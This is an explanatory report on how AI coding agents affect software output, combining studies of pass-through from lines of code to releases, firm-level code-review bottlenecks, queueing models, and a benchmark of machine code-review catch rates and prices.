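Demirer and colleagues estimated *σ* from the autocomplete results. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so in the model any gain at a later stage must come from the first. They assumed that *θ* and *σ* are the same at every stage and searched for the values that best reproduce how 228 percent more lines turned into 51 percent more files and eventually 10 percent more releases. The overall speed of the decline determines *θ*, while *σ* depends on how the decline is spread across the stages, because when inputs are strong complements most of the gain disappears at the first step. The best fit was a *θ* of about 0.75 and a *σ* of about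 0.25.

An elasticity this low means code is a very poor substitute for the work that follows it. In the worked example, if review effort fell by just over a fifth, no amount of extra code could bring output back to its old level.

The higher estimated *θ* raises the ceiling for a single stage to 59 percent, from 26 percent in the example. But a line of code must pass through five steps before it is part of a release, and the formula applies at each one. At the estimated values, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5 percent. The predicted gain from autocomplete, which increased lines of code by 228 percent, is already 9.1 percent. If the model is right, autocomplete had already given developers nearly all the gain in releases that more code alone could produce.

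Synchronous agents raised the number of releases by about twice that limit. They also raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by about three times as much as the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines of code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help directly at later stages, for example by editing across files or summarizing changes for a reviewer.

Improvements at later stages of development increase releases more because fewer steps remain before release. At the estimated values, 50 percent more lines of code would raise releases by about 6 percent, while 50 percent more pull requests would raise them by about 18 percent. A modest improvement late in the process can increase releases more than an unlimited amount of extra code at the start.

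### Verbose code and the count of lines

Coding agents tend to write more lines than a person would for the same job. If much of the 741 percent is padding, the gains shrink less than the table suggests. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study based partly on interviews, describes an extreme case in which an organization's AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month. That is 45 times as much, and one of the organization's engineers could not say what the increase was worth.

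Demirer and colleagues argue that wordy code alone does not explain the decline. Wordy code does not add commits, pull requests or releases, and the gains also shrink from one of these stages to the next. The decline also appears with autocomplete, where a person accepts or rejects every suggestion. The number of lines per commit did not fall, which suggests that developers did not start splitting their work into smaller commits. Splitting would in any case inflate the later counts and make the decline look smaller than it is.

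These answers support the decline better than they support the estimate of *σ*. The model treats the full 228 percent rise in changed lines after adopting autocomplete as autocomplete's effect, but changed lines also rose by 179 percent among people who bought GitHub Pro and by 183 percent among those who adopted Docker. The GitHub Pro figure is very imprecise, but a measure that nearly triples without AI is a weak basis for estimating autocomplete's effect.

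The result depends heavily on this choice. If the model starts from the 51 percent rise in files instead, an elasticity of 1 fits the remaining autocomplete figures about as well as 0.25 does, and at 1 there is no ceiling. The gains still shrink to 10 percent by release, but it is no longer clear whether unlimited code would hit a ceiling. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylized and the exercise suggestive.

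Much of the average rise in lines also came from developers who had previously written very few. When the economists ranked developers by their earlier output, separately for each measure, the second-busiest tenth gained 14 percent in lines, 25 percent in commits, 26 percent in pull requests and 10 percent in releases. Busy developers' gains did not drop steeply from lines to commits, but their releases still grew less than their pull requests. The gap between pull requests and releases is therefore the more convincing evidence of a bottleneck.

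### What public projects leave out

The data cover only public projects, and most companies keep their code private. Using GitHub's internal records for November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that their method identified 24 percent of the people who used asynchronous agents. The rest used them only in private projects. Among the people identified, 73 percent of agent use was public, so the study covers most of their agent use. It is less informative about engineers whose employers keep all their code private.

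Open-source projects could turn less of the extra code into finished software than companies do, because a volunteer may have nobody available to review a change or prepare a release. They could also turn more of it into finished software, since many are one-person projects whose owners can merge changes without anyone else's approval. In data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, also find that only part of the increase in code carries through to finished software, and for agents they attribute the loss to code review.

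The GitHub data include only code on each project's main branch, so most of the extra lines had already been merged, and rejected pull requests don't explain the gap between 741 percent and 20 percent. Review may account for some of the gap, but people also have to test changes together, make design decisions and judge whether they have anything worth releasing. The study shows that something after the writing of code holds back releases, but it doesn't measure these steps separately, so review is only one plausible explanation.

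### What counts as a release

Each week, Demirer and colleagues looked at the projects a developer had worked on in the past twelve weeks and counted how many had published at least one release on GitHub that week. A project that published three releases that week counts once, and a large release counts the same as a small one. If a team releases every month and agents let it put twice as much into each version, the measure shows no gain. An online shop that updates its website several times a day may never publish a GitHub release.

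The estimate also excludes anyone whose projects had no release in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. This reduces the sample for agents from about 121,000 adoptions to about 14,000. It therefore leaves out people who shipped their first program thanks to an agent, who may be the people agents help most. App stores offer a partial check on such newcomers. The number of new apps there has multiplied, but total use has not risen.

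Developers are also moving from big quarterly releases to smaller, more frequent commits, according to GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*. Because each adopter's partner comes from the previous year, part of the effect measured in the study could come from this general trend rather than from agents. The Docker comparison, which used the same years and the same kind of partner, suggests that the trend accounts for at most 23 percent more commits and 12 percent more releases.

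The release count probably misses some real improvement, especially larger releases and first-time products. But for finished work to have risen 65 percent, as pull requests did, the average release would need to contain over a third more of it than before.

### Whether later effort stays fixed

The pass-through formula assumes that people put as much effort into the later stages after adopting the agent as they did before. But an engineer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. In the worked example, doubling review hours has the same effect as doubling *φ*. Review took up only about a tenth of engineers' time before agents, so a firm could double it by spending another tenth of the working week on it.

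According to Eastwood's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer thinks firms should reassign some of their staff to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

The assumption affects the model more than it affects the measurements. Developers in the study had up to 30 weeks to rearrange their time, and the 20 percent rise in releases includes whatever they gained by doing so. The extra code by itself contributed even less to releases than the model implies if developers moved hours into later work, and more if they worked more hastily.

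Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted agents, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. Coding effort hardly changed, so developers did not shift much time away from writing code. Pull request descriptions became 77 percent longer and testing improved a little. Both changes should make review easier and so raise *φ*.

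Reviews also became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Awan found the same change in projects without agents and attributes it to a wider trend. A comparison with the previous year would therefore overstate the agents' benefit, because easier approval lets more code through. The assumption of fixed effort is roughly right for writing code but doubtful for review.

Better models can also change *φ* by producing code that needs less checking. Among Claude Code's earliest users, the gain in commits was fairly steady through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Demirer and colleagues did not measure whether that code took less time to review. If it did, the share of a coding gain that reaches users may already be higher than in their data, which end in March 2026.

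## What happens to code review when a firm adopts agents

After a firm adopts coding agents, its engineers submit about a third more pull requests and approval takes about one and a half times as long, but finished work rises by only perhaps a seventh. These are the latest estimates from Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists who tracked work at hundreds of companies from the first commit to the completed task. Their data separate review from other steps that public GitHub records combine, and provide the best evidence so far that review delays much of the extra code.

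### How the study compares firms

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. Customers connect the software to their code repositories, issue trackers, calendars, staff records and logs of AI use. Chen and Stratton can therefore see when someone opens a pull request, how reviewers respond and whether the firm finishes the related task.

They measure finished work in Jira, an issue tracker. An issue counts as resolved once its code is running in the live product. The double delivery fee on the shop's checkout page would count as one issue, however many lines or pull requests the fix took. An epic is a larger unit, such as a whole feature.

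They use a staggered difference-in-differences method, which compares firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, and combines these comparisons across adoption dates.

This works only if, without the agent, the early adopters' output would have grown like that of the other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that it probably would have, because the adoption date depends largely on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and small pilots, which has little to do with how fast its output is growing. A firm that rushed approval to prepare for a big product launch would violate the assumption.

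The estimates cover everyone at the firm, including engineers who never use the agent. If 60 percent of engineers use it and their output rises by half, the firm's output rises by 30 percent. This is one reason the gains look smaller than those in studies of individual users.

### Three versions of the results

The paper has changed a lot since January 2026. Jellyfish described a preliminary version that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and found faster coding but no significant increase in features shipped. The August version added firms and identified review as the bottleneck. The 14 November version has five more months of data and larger estimates.

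*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes the November results. The August review figures below are from *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-written article.

| After adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Work events | 300 million | 445 million |
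| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +14%, borderline significant |
| Review time | +49% | +56% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The two versions' results on finished work differ less than the table suggests. The August estimates ruled out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12 percent. November's estimate of 13.7 percent is just above that limit, but it is only borderline significant, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to about twice that size.

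Agents improved between March and August, and firms presumably used them more, so the effect could plausibly have really grown. But the later sample also has fewer firms and about 50% more events, which may explain some of the difference between versions.

Taken at face value, the November figures mean that the percentage gain in resolved issues was a little under two fifths of the gain in pull requests. Demirer and colleagues found that releases on GitHub rose about three tenths as much as pull requests. The similar drop-off between pull requests and finished work is reassuring because the two studies measure finished work differently and use very different samples.

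A count of finished issues would miss any growth in output that came from each issue becoming larger. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average predicted time did not change after firms adopted agents.

Autocomplete and chat assistants had much smaller effects than agents. The paper's August version estimates that they raised lines of code by 12 percent, commits by 9 percent and pull requests by 5 percent, though only the increase in commits was statistically significant. The November version estimates that they had essentially no effect on resolved issues.

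### More changes, and more to correct in each

Review can slow down because more changes arrive or because each change needs more correction. If there are too many changes, adding reviewers or submitting fewer unimportant changes will help. If each change needs more correction, the firm would do better to improve drafts before submitting them.

There were 23 percent more pull requests in August and 36 percent more in November. The evidence for more correction is less direct but fairly strong. According to Pipeline Mag, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose by 12 percentage points from a base of 13 percent, nearly doubling. The size of pull requests did not change significantly, so reviewers were not simply reading more code in each one. The other estimates agree, since a 44 percent rise in lines and a 36 percent rise in pull requests imply that the average pull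 request grew by only about 6 percent.

The November version also splits the delay into two parts. Pull requests waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and the active review took 58.5 percent longer. Both figures are slightly above the 56.1 percent rise in the total, presumably because the economists estimated each one separately. A larger number of changes would lengthen the wait, but it wouldn't obviously lengthen a review that has already started, unless reviewers keep switching between changes. Extra correction would lengthen the active review, and also the wait, because a reviewer who is busy with one change can't start the next.

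A rough calculation with the August figures shows how much each cause might contribute. If every pull request gets one reading, plus a second when the reviewer asks for changes, then 100 pull requests needed 113 readings before adoption. After adoption, there were 123 pull requests for every 100 before, and reviewers sent back a quarter of them, which brings the total to about 154 readings. If reviewers had still sent back only 13 percent, the total would have been 139. By this estimate, the increase in pull requests accounts for nearly two thirds of the extra readings.

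Correction plays a larger role when review work is measured by the number of comments. With 23 percent more pull requests and 35 percent more comments on each, total comments rise by about 66 percent, and the additional pull requests account for less than half of that increase. However, Pipeline Mag reports that AI tools wrote 23.3 percent of review comments in the Jellyfish data. If the 35 percent increase includes those comments, people may be writing hardly any more comments per pull request. The share of changes that reviewers send back is probably better evidence of the role of correction.

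Even that share doesn't prove that agents write worse code, because reviewers may have become stricter. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for any AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. A rule like this adds waiting and corrections even if the average draft is no worse than before. Engineers may also understand their changes less well when an agent has written them, so that reviewers raise questions the engineer would once have settled alone.

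Chen and Stratton observe averages for whole firms and interpret them with a model in which lower draft quality is one possible cause of the bottleneck. Their data therefore don't establish Pipeline Mag's conclusion that draft quality is the main problem and that adding reviewers would treat the wrong cause. Settling the question would require giving the same reviewers agent-written and human-written solutions to similar tasks, without telling them which was which.

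### Why a busy reviewer causes long delays

Queues form well before reviewers run out of time, because changes arrive irregularly. Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day. The simplest queueing model treats the team as a single reviewer who takes one change at a time, with random gaps between arrivals and random review lengths. The average time from submission to approval, in days, is then

delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

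| Changes arriving per day | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 7 | 0.33 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 10 | No limit |

A team that can review 10 changes a day has room for three more reviews when it receives 7, so it can catch up after a busy morning. When it receives 9.5 a day, it has room for only half a review more, so a backlog from Monday may still be there on Thursday.

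The 36 percent rise in pull requests would take this team from 7 a day to 9.5. The model predicts that the delay would then be six times as long, but Chen and Stratton measured an increase of only 56 percent. The predicted delay would be even longer if the model included the extra correction, which lowers the number of changes a team can clear.

One likely reason is that reviewers had more slack than the example assumes. Before agents, engineers spent only about a tenth of their time on review, and most could put off some coding when a colleague was waiting. If a team went from 5 changes a day to 6.8, its delay would rise by 56 percent, the same increase that was measured.

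Firms also added capacity. If the team that went from 7 to 9.5 arrivals raised its capacity by 14 percent, from 10 reviews a day to 11.4, its delay would grow by 56 percent instead of sixfold. The August version found that the share of workers who do reviews also rose by 14 percent. The match is a coincidence, but the finding shows that an increase of this size is realistic. The added reviewers must have come mostly from existing staff, since the same version found no significant change in employment.

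A lot of the delay doesn't depend on the length of the queue. The reviewer may be asleep, in a meeting or away for the weekend. If this adds a day to every change, a sixfold increase in the team's queueing delay raises its total delay by 125 percent, from 1.33 days to 3. People also react to a long queue in ways the model doesn't include. They ask a friend to look at an urgent fix, give up on minor changes or approve things quickly. The average time to approval may also leave out the worst cases, because a change that is never approved has no time to approval.

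Review queues on real teams are longer than the model predicts because engineers can't easily review code they don't know. Woodruff reports that in 82.8 percent of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, so a free engineer in another part of the company can't easily help. If the example team splits into two halves that each know only their own part of the codebase, each half can clear 5 changes a day and receives 3.5. The average delay then doubles from a third of a day to two thirds, although nobody is working any less. The junior engineer in the interviews had an extreme version of this problem, because only one senior engineer could approve changes to the project, and that person had time for the junior's work about once a week.

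At Jellyfish, engineers who used Bugbot, an automated reviewer, submitted about twice as many pull requests as before, but their pull requests took a median of 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5 hours for those of other engineers. The company thinks the extra changes increased competition for human reviewers' attention. This can only be part of the explanation, because if everyone's changes went to the same reviewers, the queue should have slowed the other engineers down too.

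### Whether more bugs get through

The Jellyfish data show no sign that slower review was also worse review, with tired engineers skimming a growing amount of code. Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, with the estimate showing a very slight fall. Since each developer was submitting about a third more pull requests, reported bugs per pull request fell by roughly a quarter.

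This persuaded Woodruff, who had argued two days earlier that most teams respond to the large volume of code by approving it without much thought. Woodruff now thinks the bottleneck shows that review is working, because reviewers are catching the extra mistakes and sending the code back. That fits the numbers, but they would also fit if drafts were as good as before and reviewers were asking for more small improvements.

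In the open-source projects that Awan studied, by contrast, reviews became faster and more permissive, with or without agents. Companies have more reason than volunteers to review code carefully, because they could lose customers, and they can also tell staff to spend time on it.

Bug reports are an incomplete measure of escaped defects. A misaligned button counts as much as a billing error that charges thousands of customers twice, and the study has no data on outages. Some defects also take months to surface, and many of the pull requests in the data are from the spring and summer of 2026. Woodruff adds that firms paying for a service like Jellyfish are probably more disciplined than most.

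### What this does to the cost of review

In the checkout example, reviewing a change cost $30 in a colleague's time, $20 in delay and $50 in expected losses from missed defects. Suppose the shop makes 100 such changes a month, adopts agents and sees the average effects in the November version. Suppose also that reviewers' time per change rises as much as comments do, and that the total loss from missed defects stays the same, as the bug reports suggest.

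| Monthly cost | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | $3,000 | $5,600 |
| Delay | $2,000 | $4,200 |
| Missed defects | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $10,000 | $14,800 |

The shop's review cost rises by almost half while its finished work rises by 14 percent, so review cost per finished task goes up by about 30 percent. Whether the agents pay off depends on how much writing time they save, but a firm that looks only at the cost of writing code will overestimate the benefit. The delay figure is probably too high, since many of the additional changes are likely to be less urgent than fixing a double charge at checkout.

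### Figures from the industry

Companies that sell tools to software teams have published larger effects. *AI writes faster than humans review* (2026) cites a study by Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. In organizations that adopted AI aggressively, developers had 98 percent more pull requests, reviews took 91 percent longer, the average pull request was 154 percent larger, and each developer had 9 percent more bugs.

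The figures for pull requests and review time agree in direction with Chen and Stratton's, but those for size and bugs do not. The difference in size matters because, if pull requests are two and a half times as large, a review that takes 91 percent longer is faster per line, and worse code is not needed to explain the extra time. The conclusion that each change needs more correction holds only where changes have stayed about the same size, as they did on average in the Jellyfish data.

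Faros's numbers describe heavy adopters, which may differ from other firms in many ways besides their use of AI. Two analyses of Jellyfish data show how much the method can matter. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports that full adoption of AI tools correlated with 113 percent more pull requests, and that AI-assisted pull requests were 18 percent larger. Chen and Stratton estimated an increase of 23 to 36 percent in pull requests, with no significant change in size. Part of the gap arises because the 113 percent figure is for a firm where everybody uses AI, whereas Chen and Stratton measured the average firm after adoption. The rest is probably because productive teams adopt new tools sooner.

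Studies also disagree about whether teams deliver more software with AI. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, Faros saw no change in its measures of software delivery. DORA, a long-running research programme at Google, found in 2025 that teams using more AI delivered more software but had less stable systems. The lower stability is a reason for caution about the flat number of bug reports at Jellyfish's customers.

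*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25 percent since they adopted AI tools, which is close to Chen and Stratton's estimates. Forty-five percent said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14 percent said their organization consistently applied clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

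CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now anyone can turn an idea into code, and Gill calls review "the only gate left". CodeRabbit would benefit if firms believed this, but it is a good argument. If he is right, some of the extra pull requests are for things that nobody would have considered worth building before, and reviewing them faster would do little to make them more valuable.

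*On to the Next Bottleneck*, a survey by the venture capital firm Madrona, found that when product and engineering leaders were asked where bottlenecks had moved, 57 percent named time in the review queue and 49 percent named unclear requirements. Most of the leaders, 63 percent, said they judged AI's impact mainly by anecdotes and their teams' mood. Surveys like this may well overstate the importance of review, because engineers notice a stuck pull request at once but may not notice that a feature was badly chosen until customers ignore it.

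## What a machine review costs and what it catches

A machine review now costs a few dollars or less, and the best ones catch most of the bugs that people would eventually notice. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source software. The best agent found 72 percent of the known bugs and took about ten minutes and $3 per change. An agent using a model from five months earlier found 48 percent. Agents did much worse on one company's private code. The time people spend checking the agents' findings can also cost more than the review itself.

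### How a review agent works

A review agent is a coding agent instructed to find problems in a change. Given the fix for the shop's double delivery fee, it would first read the changed lines and the recent history of the code around them. Then it would search the codebase for other uses of the delivery fee. It might find that the refund page is still written for two charges and now pays customers back too much. It could run the refund code to confirm this, then add the problem to a list of findings, with the most serious first.

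Copilot's reviewer works this way and calls tools to fetch code from outside the change, according to GitHub (2026). The documentation for a competing service, Anthropic's *Code Review*, describes several agents that search at the same time, each for a different kind of problem. A further step checks the possible problems against how the code behaves and discards false alarms. The service then removes duplicates and posts the remaining findings as comments on the relevant lines, but people decide whether to merge.

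Agents seldom run the code they review. In Yang and colleagues' tests, reading and searching made up 75 percent of the agents' steps, and running code only 8 percent. But running code can be useful. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, tried the program on them, and found that only two of the nine livestream pages it tested yielded a video ID.

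### A benchmark made of confirmed bugs

Most earlier benchmarks compared a machine's comments with those the human reviewers had left, so a machine could lose points for finding a real bug the reviewers missed, or gain them by repeating their quibbles. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, CRBugBench, instead uses bugs that people confirmed by fixing them. Each of its 1,800 tasks pairs one such bug with the pull request that introduced it.

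In 500 of the tasks, human reviewers caught the bug before the merge. To find these cases, the researchers collected 1.4 million review threads from popular open-source projects, removed comments by bots and by the code's authors, and sampled evenly across projects and years. A language model then filtered out unfounded concerns and comments about style or naming.

Another 500 tasks contain escaped defects. To find them, the researchers started from pull requests that fixed a reported bug and looked up which earlier pull request had last touched the same lines. This method can pick out a change that didn't cause the bug, such as one that only reorganized the code, so a language model checked each match. The other 800 tasks come from two very large private codebases at one company, which the researchers processed in the same way.

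They also checked 40 of the bugs by hand. They judged that 37 were real and that a reviewer could have found them with the information available.

For each task, the agent receives the title and description of the pull request and the project as it stood at the time, with all later history deleted. It is not told that there is a bug. The agent writes a ranked list of findings, and three language models from different companies vote on whether each finding describes the known bug. On a sample of 40 reviews, the models' votes closely matched the researchers' judgments. The catch rate is the share of tasks in which the known bug is among the agent's first five findings.

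This scoring doesn't penalize false alarms, except that they take up places in the top five. It also doesn't count real bugs that nobody reported, so the share of all bugs that agents catch is unknown.

### Catch rates and costs

The table shows results for the open-source tasks. The last three columns are averages over both kinds of bug.

| Model | Bugs that reviewers caught | Escaped defects | Overall catch rate | Cost per review | Minutes |
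|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 72% | $2.97 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% | 58% | $1.76 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 57% | $1.77 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 48% | 56% | $0.62 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | 48% | $1.22 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 55% | 33% | 44% | $0.13 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 23% | 33% | $0.24 | 2 |

The catch rate rose from 47.7 percent with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, to 71.9 percent with Opus 5, from July. Much of the improvement comes from longer lists of findings. Opus 4.6 reported about two findings per change and Opus 5 about six. If only the first finding counts, the catch rate rose from 36 to 42 percent. A team therefore gets the full benefit only if somebody reads the whole list.

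An Opus 5 review costs more than twice as much as an Opus 4.6 review, but the price of a given catch rate has fallen steeply. Luna, a small model, caught more bugs than Opus 4.6 at half the cost. It has since become cheaper still. At the token prices in GitHub's *How model pricing works*, the same Luna review would now cost about 12 cents. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

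Reviews have also become far more thorough for the money. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a bot that used about 3,900 tokens and cost $0.48 per pull request. Luna processed about 2.8 million tokens per review, although most of them were repeated text.

Paying for more work from the same model helps up to a point. Increasing Luna's effort setting from low to maximum raised its catch rate from about 36 to 57 percent, at 23 times the cost. Pooling five separate reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol added less than five percentage points and cost more than five times as much. Asking Sol for a more comprehensive list added slightly more than pooling did, at no extra cost. The same request had no effect on the catch rate of Opus 5, which already writes long lists.

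Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, and the main tests ran every model inside the company's Copilot command-line tool. The results also leave out the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which GitHub now offers, so the best catch rate today is probably higher.

### The bugs that agents miss

Catch rates were up to 25.5 percentage points lower on the private codebases, partly because the bugs were harder to see. In the open-source tasks, 46 percent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, and in the private ones 23 percent were. An agent had to know the project, look at other files or run the program to find the rest.

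However, this difference explains only about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen the open-source projects during training, perhaps including the later bug fixes, which would inflate their scores on those projects. The private code was certainly not in their training data, so the lower figures are the better guide for a company deciding how far to rely on machine review.

Agents also missed more bugs in pull requests that were large, mixed several kinds of change, or were meant to fix another bug. The study's estimates imply that an agent that catches 70 percent of the bugs in new features would catch about 55 percent in otherwise similar bug fixes. Yang and colleagues suspect that the agent mainly checks whether the fix works and looks less closely at what else it breaks. Severe bugs were easier to catch than minor ones, and usability problems were especially hard.

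The six strongest models usually found the right file even when they missed the bug. They opened the file containing the bug in 96 percent of their runs and commented on it in 80 percent, but identified the bug in only 56 percent.

The review agents sometimes accepted incorrect descriptions of code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model accepted it as correct. This weakness may matter more now that coding agents write many of the descriptions, since they can write convincing ones for faulty code.

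### When a human reviewer is worth adding

Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers alone catch 50 percent of the bugs in the open-source tasks, Opus 5 alone catches 71.9 percent, and the two together catch 82.1 percent. The researchers built the benchmark from equal numbers of tasks where reviewers had caught the bugs and tasks where they had missed them, so the 50 percent figure doesn't measure how good people are at reviewing.

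The combined figure is the 50 percent of bugs that people caught plus the 64.2 percent of the other half that Opus 5 found. Adding a human reviewer raises Opus 5's catch rate by 10.2 points, which represent the bugs that reviewers caught and Opus 5 missed.

Whether those 10.2 points are worth a reviewer's time depends on the damage a defect would do. With the catch rate written in, the earlier formula for review cost becomes

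review cost = H + M + D + p(1 − c)L

*H* is reviewers' time, *M* is the machine fee and *D* is delay. In the expected loss, *p* is the chance that the change contains a defect, *c* is the share of defects that review catches, and *L* is the loss if a defect escapes review.

Suppose the online shop rebuilds its gift-card payments. A colleague needs 25 minutes to review the change, at a cost of $50, and there is a 20 percent chance that the change contains a defect. The review cost and the chance of a defect are invented for illustration. The $2.97 fee for a machine review and the catch rates come from CRBugBench. For now, the example assumes that delay costs nothing.

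| Who reviews | Catch rate | Cost if an escaped defect costs $500 | $2,450 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $100 | $490 | $2,000 |
| Human | 50% | $100 | $295 | $1,050 |
| Machine | 71.9% | $31 | $141 | $565 |
| Both | 82.1% | $71 | $141 | $411 |

Adding the human to the machine review costs $50 and lowers the expected loss by 0.2 × 0.102 × *L*, or about 2 percent of *L*. It pays for itself when

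L > 50 / (0.2 × 0.102) ≈ $2,450

Adding a machine review to the human review pays for itself once a defect that gets past review costs more than about $46, if the machine's comments take no time to deal with. The choice of model matters much less. At the study's prices, using Opus 5 instead of Luna is worth the extra $2.35 once such a defect costs more than about $73.

The break-even point for the human reviewer moves a lot when the inputs change.

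| Change to the example | Points the human adds | Human pays above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | $2,450 |
| Machine's catch rate is 25.5 points lower for both kinds of bug | 23.0 | $1,090 |
| Luna replaces Opus 5 | 18.1 | $1,390 |
| People catch a quarter of bugs instead of half | 5.1 | $4,900 |
| Waiting for the human costs $20 | 10.2 | $3,430 |
| Chance of a defect is 5 percent | 10.2 | $9,800 |

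When the machine catches less, as on private code, a human reviewer is worth paying for even if an escaped defect would cost less. When the human catches less, perhaps because of a long queue of other reviews, a defect has to cost more to justify the reviewer. If an escaped defect in the payment code costs $5,000, the shop should keep its human reviewer in every case except the last. On a page for its own staff, where a defect costs $200, a human reviewer isn't worth the money in any of the cases.

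The formula leaves out what reviewers learn about the codebase and the value of having someone responsible for the decision. It also counts only bugs, although human reviewers were clearly better than agents on maintainability problems. Yang and colleagues think the evidence supports fully automatic review only for narrow, low-stakes changes, which roughly matches the example. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that some firms already go further, including a mid-sized company where machine review has largely replaced human review.

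### Whether machine comments save reviewers time

The combined catch rate assumes that people review just as carefully when they can see the machine's findings. An experiment that Yang and colleagues cite suggests that they may not. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and analyzed 72 reviews by 29 experienced developers. The developers started a third of the reviews from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a review that listed every planted problem and that they believed a machine had written.

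GPT-4's reviews identified 42 percent of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from them submitted reviews that identified a median of 50 percent, the same as developers who worked alone. If they had searched as thoroughly as those working alone, and their findings had been independent of GPT-4's, the total would have been around 71 percent. Instead, they mostly looked at the lines GPT-4 had commented on. They reported more problems overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor.

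The machine's help didn't save time either. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without help, 56 minutes with GPT-4's review and 57 with the perfect one. The differences are not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that machine reviews slow people down.

GPT-4 is out of date, and current agents would find far more of the planted problems. The result for the perfect review is harder to dismiss, because no model could write a better review. Developers still had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code. They might check less after months with a reliable tool, which a single session can't show. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code first and see the machine's findings afterwards. That should keep the two reviews independent, but it won't shorten the human one.

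Evidence from real projects also shows limited benefits. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, pull requests at one company took longer to close after it introduced a review bot, possibly because developers were fixing the problems the bot raised. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examines 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 GitHub projects and finds that reviews involving agents often reached a decision faster, but review quality was no better.

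Developers are more positive. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 of them at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the questions about how AI had changed their reviewing, 68 percent said it was faster and 11 percent said it was slower, while 78 percent said it was better and 4 percent said it was worse. But developers who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who didn't.

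The researchers think people turn to AI because they have a heavy load, which would explain the pattern. Alternatively, AI could shorten each review while the number of reviews grows enough to more than offset the time saved. People may also overestimate the speedup, as they did in METR's first trial.

One reason for doubt is the time people spend checking machine comments. In the same survey, 89 percent of those who encountered such comments said they check whether they are valid or relevant, and 56 percent said they dismiss or flag unhelpful ones. If someone paid $120 an hour spends two minutes on each of Opus 5's six findings, the checking costs $24, eight times the machine's fee. The author of the change may save a colleague some work by checking the findings first, but that time is still part of the review cost.

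### What review products charge

List prices for a machine review vary nearly a hundredfold. GitHub estimates that a Copilot review costs about $0.25 on its lightest setting, $1.50 on the middle one and $10 on the most thorough. Computing time on GitHub's servers costs extra. Cursor's *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026) gives an average price of $1.00 to $1.50 per run. Anthropic puts the average for its multi-agent service at $15 to $25 per review, and each review takes about 20 minutes.

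| Product | List price |
|---|---|
| Copilot code review | $0.25, $1.50 or $10 per review, depending on effort |
| Cursor's Bugbot | $1.00–$1.50 per review |
| Anthropic's Code Review | $15–$25 per review |
| CodeRabbit | $24–$90 per developer per month |

Cursor used to charge $40 per person per month for Bugbot, however many pull requests that person submitted. In June 2026 it began replacing this with a charge for each use, so customers whose agents open more pull requests now pay more. CodeRabbit still charges a monthly rate per developer but limits the number of pull request reviews an hour. Its three standard plans cost $24, $48 and $90 and allow five, eight and ten reviews an hour. The two cheaper plans cost about a quarter more when customers pay monthly instead of annually.

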